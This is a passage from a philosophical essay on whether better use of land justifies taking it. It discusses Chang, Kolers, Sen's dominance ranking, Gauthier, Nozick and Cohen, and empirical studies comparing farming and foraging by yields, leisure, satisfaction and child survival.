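Chang herself limits the argument about Mozart to cases in which considerations can be traded off against each other. Suppose nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's, as Robbins suspected, and one arrangement is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Under herding, the herders' welfare is 10 and the settlers' is 9. Under farming, the herders' is 9 and the settlers' is 10. Neither arrangement is better by this rule, and they are incomparable. If the herders' welfare under farming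 rises from 9 to 10, farming becomes better. A small change has then made incomparable things comparable, and the argument about Mozart depends on the assumption that this can't happen.

The right reading may therefore depend on who is comparing what. A woman deciding whether to herd or farm can weigh freedom against security in her own life and may find the two lives on a par. A government weighing the herders' losses against the settlers' gains may find them incomparable unless it has a way to compare different people's welfare.

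Parity makes the settler's claim false, as incomparability does, but Chang thinks it leaves people with more grounds for choosing. When the reasons they already have don't settle a choice between things on a par, they can create new ones by committing themselves to one option. A woman who commits herself to herding then has a reason to turn down a slightly more comfortable farm. This plausibly explains how people hold to a way of life without thinking that everyone else's is worse. But the settlers can commit themselves to farming too, and their commitment gives the herders no reason to leave. Parity therefore doesn't help to decide who gets a valley that both peoples want.

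### Kolers on what land is

All these arguments assume the two peoples are comparing uses of the same thing. Avery Kolers, a philosopher at the University of Louisville, thinks they may disagree about what land is. In *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights*, Kolers (2017) uses "ethnogeography" for a culture's beliefs about what land is and how people relate to it. In the ethnogeography he calls Anglo-American, land is either a resource or waste. He says this view might be perfectly sensible as far as it goes, but that the people who hold it seldom notice that it belongs to their culture. Individuals may live by it without believing it. A farmer may think of his fields as sacred, but if the bank, the tax office and the courts all treat them as an asset, he will often have to do the same.

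Kolers concludes that efficiency can't settle who should have the land. If everyone once owned the earth in common, as Locke thought, anyone who fences off a piece has to show that the others are no worse off. That requires a single measure of what the others gain and lose. According to Kolers, Europeans and indigenous peoples had no such measure, because they disagreed about whether economic output should decide the matter, or was even relevant. He sees the same disagreement today between transnational companies and peasants.

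He also reverses the better-use argument. He says that, at least within limits, the best use of a place depends on who has a right to it. That right must then come from something other than better use.

Kolers's main example is the Nukak, a nomadic people of the rainforest in what is now Colombia. The anthropologist Gustavo Politis reported in 1996 that the Nukak create the patches of food they move between. They camp, leave waste that rots into compost and move on, and their old camps become "wild orchards" of edible plants. An outsider such as a court could easily mistake one of these orchards for natural growth and award it to another claimant.

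Locke's method would make the same mistake here, because he credits the fruit of unfenced land to nature. But a follower of Locke could correct the figures and still count food. The case is therefore better evidence that outsiders miscount what nomads produce than that the two sides share nothing that can be counted.

### Lowering the bar for use

Some political theorists have tried to keep Locke's idea without his requirement that land be fenced and ploughed. As Kolers describes their proposals, David Miller asks whether a people has increased the material value of its territory, and Tamar Meisels asks whether it has built infrastructure there. Both try to set a standard for use that indigenous and nomadic peoples can meet.

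Kolers thinks this strategy leads to a dilemma. If the nomads' way of using land still counts as waste, other people may take the land, even though this would end the nomads' livelihoods and, in many cases, their lives. If it doesn't count as waste, practically nothing does, and the test no longer excludes anyone. He argues that if a people earns its claim by achieving something, it must be possible to fail, and failure must have consequences.

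The second half of the dilemma seems too hasty. A bar could be low enough for the Nukak to clear and still exclude a company that holds a forest it has never entered. The Nukak might even clear Miller's bar fairly easily, if orchards count as material value.

Kolers's stronger objection is that a low bar addresses underuse but ignores misuse. A company that blows the top off a mountain to get at the coal, or contaminates soil with uranium waste, has used the place and probably built roads there. Such companies would also meet the low bar, which was meant to be fair to people like the Nukak. Miller's later view, that hunter-gatherers can have a claim because they use land sustainably, partly avoids this objection and brings him closer to Kolers.

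### Full by whose standard?

Kolers would replace efficiency with what he calls plenitude, or fullness. In his earlier book, *Land, Conflict, and Justice* (Kolers 2009), he says that a place is full if it is internally diverse and distinct from other places. A city is full in this sense, but the rubble left by a war is not, even though it contains many objects. A place can be full without many people, and keeping people out of a forest may be the way to keep it full. Those who claim a place must also plan to keep it full in perpetuity.

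Plenitude is always relative to a perspective. Kolers writes that he sees little variety when he drives through rural Kentucky, but that other people do. The Nukak know the forest's routes and boundaries, what to eat there and how to build a shelter. To them the forest is full, while an industrial city would be a wasteland with nothing to eat and nowhere to sleep. Each people therefore proposes its own criterion and shows that the place meets it. Outsiders can check this without sharing the criterion, by seeing whether the claimants can draw maps of the place, grow crops there or solve its drainage problems. To settle disputes, Kolers would begin by asking what is there and seeing who knows it, rather than asking who believes the place is sacred.

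A people can fail this test, so it avoids the dilemma that Kolers poses for Miller and Meisels, but it does so partly by relying on a universal standard. Each people defines fullness for itself but must be able to maintain it for ever. Magni, in a review of the book, describes sustainability as a minimum requirement of Kolers's theory. Suppose a people believed that the world would end in their grandchildren's time and that leaving any of it unused would be ungrateful. They might be using the valley perfectly by their own criterion, but Kolers would have to reject their claim.

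Like Vattel, Kolers relies on a standard that he thinks is correct whatever the inhabitants value. He even keeps a version of Vattel's concern with food, saying that any theory of territory has to recognise that everyone's stomach must be filled somehow. Sustainability is easier to defend than a duty to plough, because most peoples want their way of life to continue. But it still needs a defence, and Kolers can't give one just by pointing out that peoples see land differently.

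Plenitude works best as a threshold. Kolers says it can also show how much support each claim deserves, but this is hard to reconcile with letting each people set its own criterion. If the forest is full by the Nukak's criterion and a wheat farm is full by the farmers', there is no obvious scale for comparing how full they are.

Kolers accepts that two peoples may both have a good claim to the same place. One way he gives to choose between them is that emptying a place undermines a claim, just as filling it supports one. That counts against settlers who drive out the hunters. But he also thinks that having lived somewhere in the past does not by itself support a claim. If others have logged, burned and ploughed a forest, he says, it is no longer the same place. The people they evicted deserve reparations and somewhere to live in their own way, but not necessarily at the same coordinates.

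Suppose the hunters' grandchildren return to the valley to find well-kept farms, and no longer know how to live there by hunting. On Kolers's view, their claim to the valley may have lapsed, while the settlers' grandchildren have a good one. A theory meant to protect peoples like the hunters would then favour settlers who had finished converting the valley to farmland over those who had only begun.

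Kolers can condemn some ruinous uses. A people that poisons soil it means to farm fails its own test. He also makes care for the climate and for the ecosystems that sustain civilisation central to a state's territorial claims, so he rules out uses that damage these, whatever the users think of them. Mountaintop mining is harder for him to condemn. Suppose a company flattens a mountain, sows grass on the rubble and keeps a golf course there permanently. Because the course has eighteen different holes and greenkeepers who know every slope and drain, the place is full by the company's criterion and can stay full.

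Kolers could object to burning the coal, but that objection is about the climate and would not apply if the company had flattened the mountain only to build a golf course. To condemn flattening the mountain, he would have to say that the forest was more diverse than the golf course, or better in some other way, by a measure the company doesn't accept.

### Ranking uses without ranking lives

People can usually rank two uses of land without ranking two ways of life. Farmers argue about whether to drain a field, and hunters about whether to burn the undergrowth to attract deer, without having to ask whether farming is better than hunting.

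The settlers, however, want to use a ranking of land uses to decide who should live in the valley. If the hunters lose the valley, they also lose hunting, and a comparison in calories leaves out most of that loss. The settlers therefore need a wider comparison between ways of life, which may have no answer. Locke made both kinds of comparison. His ratio of ten to one is about acres, and it could be right even if there is no truth about whether an American king or an English day-labourer has the better life.

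Pluralism therefore helps the people who hold the land more when more of their life depends on that land. The homeowners in New London objected strongly to losing their houses, but most could have lived in much the same way elsewhere in the city, so the claim that ways of life can't be ranked was of little use to them. It is more useful to herders who lose one of several pastures, and most useful to hunters who lose their only valley.

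Ranking the two lives would not settle every question about use either. Even if the hunters had the better life, they might be letting silt fill a spring that they and the deer drink from. A settler who showed them how to clear the spring would be offering a better use of the valley by the hunters' own standards, and they could accept it without becoming farmers.

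## The view that some uses are better by every standard

When a settler clears silt from the hunters' spring, the spring becomes better by everyone's standard, because everyone in the valley drinks the water and nobody has a use for the silt. The settler and the hunters can agree on this and still disagree about what makes a life go well, including whether food matters more than attachment to a place.

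Amartya Sen turned this idea into a general method, which he later called the intersection approach. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he examined the statistics economists use to compare inequality between income distributions. Each has some arbitrary feature, and they can rank the same two distributions differently. Sen proposed ranking one distribution as more unequal than another only when every measure in a chosen set ranks them that way, and leaving other pairs unranked.

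Let S be the set of standards. On this view, a use x is at least as good overall as a use y if x is at least as good as y by every standard in S. If x is also strictly better by at least one of them, x dominates y over S. This ranking is consistent, since if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. It is usually incomplete, because two uses are unranked whenever the first is better by one standard and the second is better by another. It needs no weights or common unit, so it works even if food and attachment to a place are incommensurable.

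### Clean pasture, poisoned pasture and plough

Suppose herders live in the valley, and a smelter upstream may or may not foul their stream. The scores here are invented.

| Standard | Grazing, clean pasture | Grazing, poisoned pasture | Ploughing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the valley feeds | 100 | 60 | 400 |
| Free hours a day | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Old graves left undisturbed, out of ten | 10 | 10 | 4 |

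Clean grazing dominates poisoned grazing. It feeds more people, it leaves them more free time because they have fewer sick animals, and the graves are the same either way. But neither clean grazing nor ploughing dominates the other, since ploughing feeds four times as many people but does worse on free time and the graves. No amount of extra wheat would change this, because even if the ploughed valley fed 4,000 people, they would still have three free hours a day.

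Dominance also does not rank grazing on poisoned pasture against ploughing. It shows only that the herders would do better on clean pasture, which is a reason to clean up the stream. Settlers who find herders on a ruined pasture therefore cannot use dominance to argue that the land needs new users.

### What happens when someone adds a standard

Adding a standard to S cannot reverse a strict ranking. Suppose clean grazing dominates poisoned grazing over the three standards in the table, and someone proposes a fourth. If clean grazing does at least as well by the fourth standard, it still dominates. If it does worse, neither use dominates the other. Poisoned grazing cannot dominate because it still feeds fewer people, and a dominant use must do at least as well by every standard.

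The smelter's profits are a standard of this kind. If the owner makes more money by letting waste into the stream, adding profit to S removes the ranking, because the poisoned pasture is no longer worse by every standard considered. A new standard can also break a tie. Two routes to the summer pasture might be equal in food, free time and graves, and differ only in how many nesting birds the herds trample. If harm to birds is added to S, the route on which fewer birds are trampled dominates.

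Leaving standards out of S can produce a ranking that would not hold if they were included. Without the graves and the free hours, for example, ploughing dominates grazing. Adding an irrelevant standard can at worst hide a ranking that ought to hold. Someone who wants to take another people's land because of a ranking therefore has good reason to include doubtful standards. That reason is weaker for someone deciding whether to stop a poisoning, because a hidden ranking may leave the stream polluted.

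### Who decides which standards count

If S includes every standard that anybody holds, almost no use dominates another. A neighbour who hates the herders may prefer the poisoned pasture because it will drive them away, and his preference alone would stop the clean pasture from dominating it. Most people would exclude his standard, but if standards can be excluded, the settlers can propose excluding those that give weight to the graves.

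In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen relies on public reasoning, in which people expose their priorities to criticism, including criticism from outside their own society. They then rank options only where the surviving priorities agree. Spite probably fails this test. The smelter's profits may pass, since they pay wages, and so may the herders' concern for their dead. The procedure is sensible, but it depends on judgments about which reasons are good, and dominance was supposed to make those judgments unnecessary. It also assumes that the herders are present and that the others are listening to them.

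The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier proposed four criteria for comparing ways of life in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a book that tries to derive morality from bargains that self-interested people would accept. Sauvé (2020), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, lists these criteria for "higher stages of human development" as material well-being, breadth of opportunity, average life-span and density of population. Gauthier thought the way of life that Europeans brought to North America was better than the existing one by all four.

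Sauvé points out that the list omits a society's capacity to sustain its standard of living. That omission could be decisive, because farming that feeds more people for a century and then exhausts the soil would do worse by that standard. González-Castán, in *El contractualismo liberal de Gauthier como falsa ideología*, objects that the two societies judge benefits by incommensurable criteria. Dominance does not require a common unit, but his examples support a better objection. He says that for some ways of life, a denser population is not necessarily good, nor is the chance to become mayor of a town if one can no longer hunt as before.

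Few people would dispute that long life belongs in S, but population density is much harder to defend. Vattel counted it because he thought the earth was filling up, but to a hunter more people in the valley means fewer deer. Breadth of opportunity also depends on how one counts. The Europeans brought many new occupations and made it much harder to live by hunting. Someone who treats this as a gain has decided that the number of options matters more than which ones they are.

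### Eve's enclosure

Even if farming did dominate hunting, it would not follow that the farmers may take the land. To reach that conclusion, Gauthier uses a principle adapted from Locke's condition that whoever takes land must leave enough and as good for others. As Torek (1994) explains it in *Liberties, Not Rights*, people may not improve their own situation through dealings that worsen someone else's, compared with how each would have fared in the other's absence.

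Gauthier's example is an island that several families use in common. Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for herself. If she can count on keeping the others out, she can farm intensively and live better on a small area. She gives up her claim to the rest, so the others may have more room than before, and they can trade with her for what she grows. Gauthier concludes that she wrongs nobody by enclosing the land. He adds that anyone who restored common use would benefit at the expense of most of the islanders, so Eve has a right to exclude the others.

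The example fits the valley badly. The other islanders gain room because Eve stops using land she used to share with them. Settlers from overseas had no share in the hunters' valley to give up, so the hunters would lose land and gain only the benefits of trade and new techniques.

Torek finds a gap in the argument even on the island. He imagines a man, Proudhon, who takes some of Eve's crop and compensates her for her labour and for the use she meant to make of it. She is no worse off than if he had never existed, so he has not broken Gauthier's principle. But he has not paid the price she would have asked, which an owner with exclusive rights could have insisted on. Someone who would have farmed Eve's fertile plot in her absence might even take part of the crop without compensating her, since they would only be recovering what they had lost through her presence. Torek concludes that the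 principle gives people wide liberties to use land but few rights to keep others from interfering. On this reading, the settlers could plough the hunting ground, as they would have done if there had been no hunters, and the hunters could pull down the fences and hunt there, as they would have done if there had been no settlers.

Gauthier nonetheless applied his theory to North America. According to González-Castán, he held that the Europeans made it possible for many more people to live longer and more comfortably, and that occupying the land need not have been unjust if the Indians had been free either to join the new way of life or to keep their own. He also thought the Indians had no grounds to complain that the Europeans settled without asking them. In his view, they could not have agreed in advance because they could not have understood what the new technology would make possible.

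The hunters' ignorance of farming may explain why asking them on the first day would have been pointless. It doesn't explain why the settlers could not have farmed a small plot with permission, let the hunters watch for ten years and then asked. The settlers, for their part, had never lived by hunting and could not easily judge how much the hunters would lose by giving it up. And the hunters could choose between joining the settlers and carrying on as before only where enough land remained for hunting.

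### Griffin and Flanagan

Gauthier had defended a similar view in a 1979 review. He argued that recognising aboriginal rights in Canada would require fairly little of the European majority, and far less than indigenous peoples were claiming. Nicholas Griffin (1981), in *Aboriginal Rights*, replied that the argument works only if different moral principles apply to different peoples, with the Europeans getting the more protective set. It is fair to test any better-use argument by whether it applies the same principles to everyone. If it is enough to leave the previous users materially no worse off, a developer could take a Canadian farmer's field on the same conditions, and few Canadians would accept that.

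Griffin also noticed that when Gauthier applies his principle, he almost always says that the people who lose the land become better off, although the principle guarantees only that they end up materially no worse off. The principle would allow the settlers to keep the entire gain, so describing the result as an improvement for the hunters makes the principle sound more generous than it is.

In *The Agricultural Argument and Original Appropriation*, the political scientist Thomas Flanagan (1989) examined the case for farming in Locke, Vattel and John Winthrop, the first governor of the Massachusetts Bay Colony. Flanagan found the argument consistent in form, because under it Indians and Europeans have the same right to claim unowned land. But he also found that it covered only a small part of the land the Europeans acquired. Many of the peoples who lost land, such as the Cherokee, were already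 farmers.

Griffin (1989), in *Reply to Professor Flanagan*, answered that the inhabitants had already appropriated the land, so what the Europeans did was more like "second-hand original appropriation". An equal right to claim unowned land doesn't help settlers if the land has owners. Griffin thought the proper question was whether one group may demand that another change its way of life to solve the first group's problems. In a rejoinder, Flanagan said he had never offered the agricultural argument as a satisfactory justification for the seizure of North America, so the two disagreed less than the exchange suggests. He thought the real issue was sovereignty.

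Griffin's question also bears on how to measure the hunters' losses. Suppose they would be as well off as before if they learned to farm. Anyone who concludes that they are no worse off assumes that having to give up hunting is not itself a loss.

### No worse off than what

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people may take permanent ownership of an unowned thing unless this makes others who can no longer use it freely worse off. His baseline for judging this is how they would have fared if the thing had stayed in general use.

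*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (G. A. Cohen, 1986) gives the example of someone who encloses a common beach and charges a dollar a day to use it, but clears up the litter every night. If everyone who uses the beach would rather pay a dollar for it clean than have it free and dirty, the enclosure satisfies Nozick's condition, because the clean beach is worth at least as much to them as the free access they lose.

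Cohen then imagines two people, A and B, who live off common land. A takes so much of it that B can no longer survive on the rest, and hires B to work on the land A took. Cohen uses letters for the quantities of wheat, and the numbers below are invented to fit them.

| Situation | A's bushels | B's bushels | Who gives the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common use | 10 | 10 | Nobody |
| A takes the land | 15 | 11 | A |
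| B takes the land and organises it better | 17 | 13 | B |

Both people get more wheat when A takes the land than under common use, but B now works under A's direction. Cohen says that if this counts as a loss, nobody can tell whether A has met Nozick's condition until someone puts a value on that loss. He finds it extraordinary that libertarians should overlook this, since they think it so important for people to be in charge of their own lives. Control over one's own work is a further standard, and once it is added to S, A's enclosure no longer ranks above common use.

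Cohen doesn't rest his case on control, though, and counts only bushels from then on. His next objection concerns the last row of the table, where B takes the land and both get more wheat than they would from A. A's claim still satisfies Nozick's condition, because Nozick compares it only with common use. Cohen also considers a case in which only B knows how to organise the work. A can take the land first, hire B to design the improvements and keep most of the gain. Nozick's condition therefore doesn't even require the taker to be the better user.

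The natural correction is to compare the taking with every reasonable alternative, including B's ownership, an equal division and joint control. Cohen thinks this test would be too strict. Under almost any economic system, somebody would have done better under some reasonable alternative, so hardly any system would pass. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, argues that any appropriation of natural resources leaves others worse off in a way the condition forbids, and concludes that nobody owns natural resources. Much as with S, a defender of taking land has to limit the alternatives somehow and defend that limit.

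### Living standards and independence

Even with an agreed baseline, people can be worse off in one respect and better off in another. Widerquist (2010), in *Lockean Theories of Property*, notes that some writers judge whether people are worse off by their standard of living and others by their independence, meaning their ability to make a living without working for somebody else. Well-paid workers who own no land may have lost their independence without any fall in their standard of living. Locke used standard of living when he compared the American king with the English day-labourer.

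A possible reply is that workers who can choose among many employers don't depend on any particular one. Widerquist reports that the philosopher Eric Mack defends this view and that Locke probably held it. The reply has some force in a large town, but less in a valley with a handful of farms, where hunters with no experience of ploughing would all be looking for work at once. Widerquist also doubts that the living-standard version succeeds even if its standard is accepted. The average person today is plausibly richer than people were before farming, but the condition is supposed to protect everyone, and it is much less plausible that nobody is worse off.

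In *The Problem of Property*, Widerquist treats freedom as "the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people", and he argues for an unconditional income large enough to meet basic needs. If the settlers in the valley paid every hunter such an income for life, the hunters might keep both their standard of living and their independence from employers.

But they would not be able to hunt, and they would have lost the graves. One of Widerquist's examples, taken from Matthew Kramer, illustrates the same point about Locke's phrase "enough and as good". A man shoots a rhinoceros and leaves plenty for anyone else who wants to shoot one. His neighbour, who believes that rhinos are sacred and that people should leave them all alone, has lost something that mattered to him even though there are plenty left for him to shoot. "As good", like "better", needs a standard.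 The settlers could say that they had left the hunters no worse off by every standard only if S included the hunters' own reasons for valuing the valley, and then ploughing it would normally fail.

### What counts as waste

As Widerquist notes, Locke used "waste" to mean simply disuse. Dominance suggests a narrower meaning, on which people waste something if they could use it in another way that is better by some standard and no worse by any. Examples are leaving meat to rot when a hungry neighbour would gladly carry it home, and carelessly fouling a stream when someone could stop the leak without giving anything up. Leaving a valley unploughed is not waste in this sense as long as the people who live there value something that ploughing would destroy.

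This meaning is narrow enough for both peoples to accept, and it covers some uses that are hard to condemn by the users' own criterion, as Kolers found with a flattened mountain. If the company could get the same coal just as cheaply and leave the forest standing, it gained nothing by destroying the forest. Usually, though, the destructive method is cheaper, so leaving the forest standing is not better by every standard. Anyone who still condemns the mine then has to argue either that the company's profit should not count or that the forest outweighs it. The second argument requires a way to weigh the forest against the profit, which dominance does not provide.

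When one use is better by every standard, the people who already hold the land can usually make the improvement themselves. If they don't, the settlers could make it for them without taking the valley.

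## Whether rankings of land use change with the measure

Evidence can partly settle whether farming outranks hunting by every plausible measure, as a clear spring outranks a silted one. Agronomists, anthropologists and survey researchers have measured enough real uses of land to check how often the measures agree.

Rankings can also differ because researchers disagree about the facts, such as how much an acre yielded. The choice of standard matters only if changing the measure reverses the order while the facts stay the same.

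### Maize and wheat

Locke's ratios leave out the Americans who farmed. In *The Paradox of Plows and Productivity* (2011), Jane Mt.Pleasant, a crop scientist at Cornell University, estimates that Iroquois farmers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries produced three to five times as much grain per acre as wheat farmers in Europe. She gives two reasons. The Iroquois did not plough, so their soil kept more of the organic matter that feeds a crop, and maize can yield more than wheat, partly because it photosynthesises differently and partly because its grain contains less protein.

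The maize farmers still come first if we count protein instead of grain, but their lead shrinks to between two and four times, because wheat is about 12% protein and maize about 9%. They also lead on energy, because the two grains have similar calories per kilogram. All three measures depend mainly on the weight of the grain, so it is not surprising that they give the same ranking.

By output per acre, the measure Locke used, English wheat may well have ranked second. Food per day's work, which he never counted, might give a different order. A household with a plough and oxen can usually cultivate more land than one with hoes, so a European farmer may have harvested less from each acre but more for each day of labour.

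The ranking also depends on how many years it covers. American farmers took over the Iroquois lands at the end of the eighteenth century and ploughed them. Within fifty years, maize yields in five counties of western New York had dropped below thirty bushels an acre, and yields recovered only when farmers began to counter the effects of ploughing. A comparison of the first few harvests might not have shown this decline.

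Researchers also disagree about the yields themselves. *Resetting Archaeological Interpretations of Precontact Indigenous Agriculture* (Hart and Winchell-Sweeney 2023) sets out the rival estimates for eastern North America. Mt.Pleasant thinks farmers on good soils could sustain 25 to 50 bushels of maize an acre, while the estimates that have most influenced archaeologists are between 8 and 12. Locke's English acre bore 20 bushels of wheat, so maize ranks above wheat on Mt.Pleasant's estimate and below it on the lower ones. The ranking changes even though the measure is bushels per acre in both cases, and no argument about standards could settle which estimate is right.

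The low estimates assume that fields without manure soon ran out of nitrogen. Hart and Winchell-Sweeney tested this on charred maize from three Mohawk villages of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Plants tend to contain more of a heavier form of nitrogen when the soil has more nitrogen available, and the ratios in the maize indicate that the farmers maintained their soil's nitrogen for as long as people lived in each village, about 20 to 30 years. This is good evidence against rapid exhaustion, but it doesn't measure the harvest, so it is still uncertain how much more maize yielded than wheat.

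### Two ways to plant the same field

Comparing two ways of planting one field involves fewer unknowns. Mt.Pleasant (2016), in *Food Yields and Nutrient Analyses of the Three Sisters*, studied the Iroquois practice of growing maize, beans and squash together on small mounds. She took yields from field trials at two sites in New York over three years, with pumpkin as the squash, and calculated how many active adults a hectare could supply, assuming that each needs 2,500 kilocalories and 60 grams of protein a day.

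Maize grown alone yields 3,258 kilograms a hectare, against 2,933 when it is grown with two other crops. The order reverses for energy, since the three crops together supply enough for 13.42 people and maize alone supplies enough for 13.03. The mixed field has a clearer lead on protein, with enough for 15.86 people against 14.05. A field of pumpkins produces more edible food by weight than either, at nearly 14 tonnes, but most of that is water, and its calories would support fewer than six people.

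In Mt.Pleasant's figures, the mixed field yields more energy than maize alone only if pumpkin seeds count as food. She counts them, although the historical record hardly mentions the Iroquois eating them, because she finds it hard to believe that they would have ignored such a rich food. If we remove the seeds from her figures, maize alone yields about 0.2% more energy. Harvests vary far more than that from year to year, so the two fields are best treated as tied on energy. Even without the seeds, the mixed field yields about 7% more protein, and its pumpkins provide vitamin A, which she lists as absent from maize.

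In the trials, the researchers used fertiliser to imitate soils that had never been ploughed, so the absolute yields are less certain than the comparison between fields. They also found that beans and pumpkins made little difference to the maize yield, so even the higher maize yield from maize grown alone may be partly due to chance.

A farmer who wanted all three foods could also plant them separately. Mt.Pleasant considers a field divided into 80% maize, 10% beans and 10% pumpkins. This divided field supplies 11.25 people with energy and 13.05 with protein, fewer than the mixed field in both cases. By her figures, the mixed field also produces more maize, more pumpkin flesh and more seeds. It very nearly dominates the divided field, but it yields about 74 kilograms of beans and the divided field yields 79. Few people would choose between the fields on the basis of five kilograms of beans,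 but the mixed field is worse when measured by beans alone. If strict dominance fails between two ways of growing the same three crops, it is unlikely to hold between farming and hunting.

Mt.Pleasant cites Arthur Parker, who reported in 1910 that the Iroquois planted the crops together because it saved time and labour, and because they believed three inseparable spirits guarded the plants, which would not thrive apart. Someone with that belief might keep the crops together even if planting them separately fed more people. In this case, planting them together is better by all three standards of labour, belief and protein.

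### Calories grown and calories eaten

Modern cropland provides a larger reversal. Around the year 2000, farmers in the United States grew enough calories on each hectare to feed 16.1 people at 2,700 kilocalories a day, while farmers in India grew enough for 6.5. But two thirds of the American calories went to animals, which use most of what they eat to stay alive. Cattle return about 3% of the calories in their feed as beef, and dairy cows about 40% as milk. Once these losses and the crops used for fuel and other products are subtracted, an American hectare fed 5.4 people and an Indian hectare 5.9. China came second to the United States in calories grown but first in calories that reached people, with enough for 8.4 people per hectare.

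These estimates cover 41 crops, which supply more than 90% of the world's crop calories. They leave out grazing and assign losses to the country that grew the crop, even if the animals that ate it lived elsewhere. They measure how many people a hectare could feed, not who got the food, so they don't show that Indians ate better than Americans.

The new measure is no more neutral than the old one. It counts a calorie of beef the same as a calorie of rice, though most people who can afford beef don't value them equally. If they pay more for the beef than the maize fed to the cattle would have sold for as flour, a ranking by price may favour feeding the maize to cattle. People's need for protein as well as calories does little to justify the practice, since in the same estimates only 27% of the plant protein that American farmers grew reached people in any form.

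The two measures seem to have moved further apart since then. In the earlier estimates, people ate 55 of every 100 crop calories directly, 36 went to animals and 9 to other uses. Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?*, which summarises an update of this work, puts the figures at 45, 40 and 15. Yields can therefore rise while a smaller share of the crop feeds people.

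### Satisfaction with little money

Locke inferred from an American king's poorer food, lodging and clothes that he lived worse than an English labourer. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about such inferences. The researchers asked 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The communities lived mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and only 64% of the households received any cash during the study.

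Average satisfaction across the 19 sites was 6.8. Four sites averaged above 8, as high as the richest countries, although most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Ranking the sites by possessions gives a very different order from ranking them by satisfaction. People in the Ordos Desert in northern China owned the most, with about $4,376 of shop-bought goods per person, but their average satisfaction was 5.3. Farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala owned about $560 per person and had the highest average satisfaction, 8.6.

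Better-off people still tended to be more satisfied, but their estimated wealth accounted for only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction between individuals. When the researchers took account of which village each person lived in, they could explain about 35%, and the villages' average wealth doesn't seem to account for the increase.

These results undermine the inference that people with few goods have bad lives, but they do not rank hunting above farming. The lowest average, 5.1, also came from farmers, in the Chiredzi district of Zimbabwe. The researchers had chosen the sites for a project on climate change, so they are not a representative sample of small-scale societies. Income was estimated from the local prices of ten household goods and left out livestock, which may be most of what a herder owns.

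Even among surveys of how people judge their lives, the link with income can differ. In the Gallup World Poll, people imagine a ladder with the best possible life at the top and say which step they are on. Countries' scores rise steeply with income. In the World Values Survey, people say how satisfied they are, and Galbraith and colleagues found no significant relation between countries' averages and their incomes in the latest round. That survey covers only 40% of the countries in the Gallup poll, which may partly explain the difference. But in countries that both surveys cover, its scores are a full point higher on average, and earlier comparisons found the largest gaps where incomes were low. People may think more about wealth and rank when they picture a ladder than when they are simply asked how satisfied they are.

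Similar studies have had mixed results. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* found that the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, reported being happier than Poles. But *Happy just because* found that people in three Indigenous societies were, on average, only slightly more satisfied than neutral. The Global Flourishing Study surveyed over 200,000 people in 22 countries and reported in 2025 that Indonesia ranked first on a combined score that included health, meaning and relationships. Japan, a far richer country, ranked last.

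All these comparisons assume that a score of 7 means the same thing everywhere. *Happy just because* warns that cultures differ in how they express happiness, and that researchers may impose Western ideas of it on people who think about their lives differently. The title refers to the many satisfied people in the study who gave no detailed reason for their answer.

Researchers can check whether people in different countries use the life satisfaction scale the same way by asking them to score an imaginary person's life, then using their answers to adjust the scores they give themselves. Viola Angelini and colleagues did this with people over fifty in ten European countries in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (2014), and the adjustment changed how the countries ranked. If Danes and Italians use the scale differently, Guatemalan farmers and Mongolian herders probably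 do too. A difference of half a point between two peoples is therefore weak evidence that one lives better. The gap of more than three points between Guatemala and the Ordos Desert is harder to dismiss, though nobody has made the same adjustment there.

### Leisure and children among the Agta

Distant countries are also hard to compare because they differ in much more than how people use land. The Agta of the northern Philippines allow a closer comparison because some mostly fish and gather while others have taken up farm work. Mark Dyble and colleagues recorded what 359 people in ten communities were doing at regular times of day, and published the results in 2019 as *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta hunter-gatherers*. They estimated that, not counting chores at home, people who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week and people who mainly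 foraged about 20. The difference was greatest for women, who had about half as much leisure in the communities that farmed most as in those that only foraged.

This is better evidence about land use than the satisfaction surveys, because the people compared share a language, a region and much of their culture. But the researchers did not decide who farmed, and families who took up farm work may already have differed from the others. Agta foragers also trade some of their catch for rice grown by neighbouring farmers, so their leisure depends partly on other people's farming. If everyone in the region foraged, there would be no rice to trade for and probably not enough fish.

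Abigail Page and colleagues had earlier compared Agta camps by health and family size in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (2016). People in more settled camps had more infections, and more of their children died. But women who had settled and grew crops had so many more births that they had more surviving children. Mobile foraging therefore ranks higher by a child's chance of surviving, while settled farming ranks higher by the number of surviving children. These measures are nearly the same and come from the same real families' births and deaths, yet their rankings differ, much as rankings by average and total welfare can.

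### Where farming and industry clearly lead

Farming leads some rankings by such a wide margin that better data would be unlikely to reverse them. Most foraging peoples that anthropologists have described lived at less than one person per square kilometre, although some fishing peoples on the Pacific coast of North America lived more densely. By Mt.Pleasant's figures, a square kilometre of maize, beans and squash could meet the energy needs of over 1,300 people. Even if farmers planted one hectare in a hundred and left the rest as forest, they could feed about 13 people per square kilometre. Vattel was right that farming supports more people, and anyone who accepts his measure should accept his ranking.

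The ranking is less clear when the measure is child deaths. *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (2013), by Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, compiles historical and anthropological records. Among hunter-gatherers, about 27% of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Rates in past farming societies, from ancient times until the modern era, were almost the same. Earlier foragers may have done somewhat better or worse, since the foragers anthropologists studied often lived on poor land and caught diseases from outsiders. Either way, the records give a settler of Locke's time little reason to claim that farming kept more children alive.

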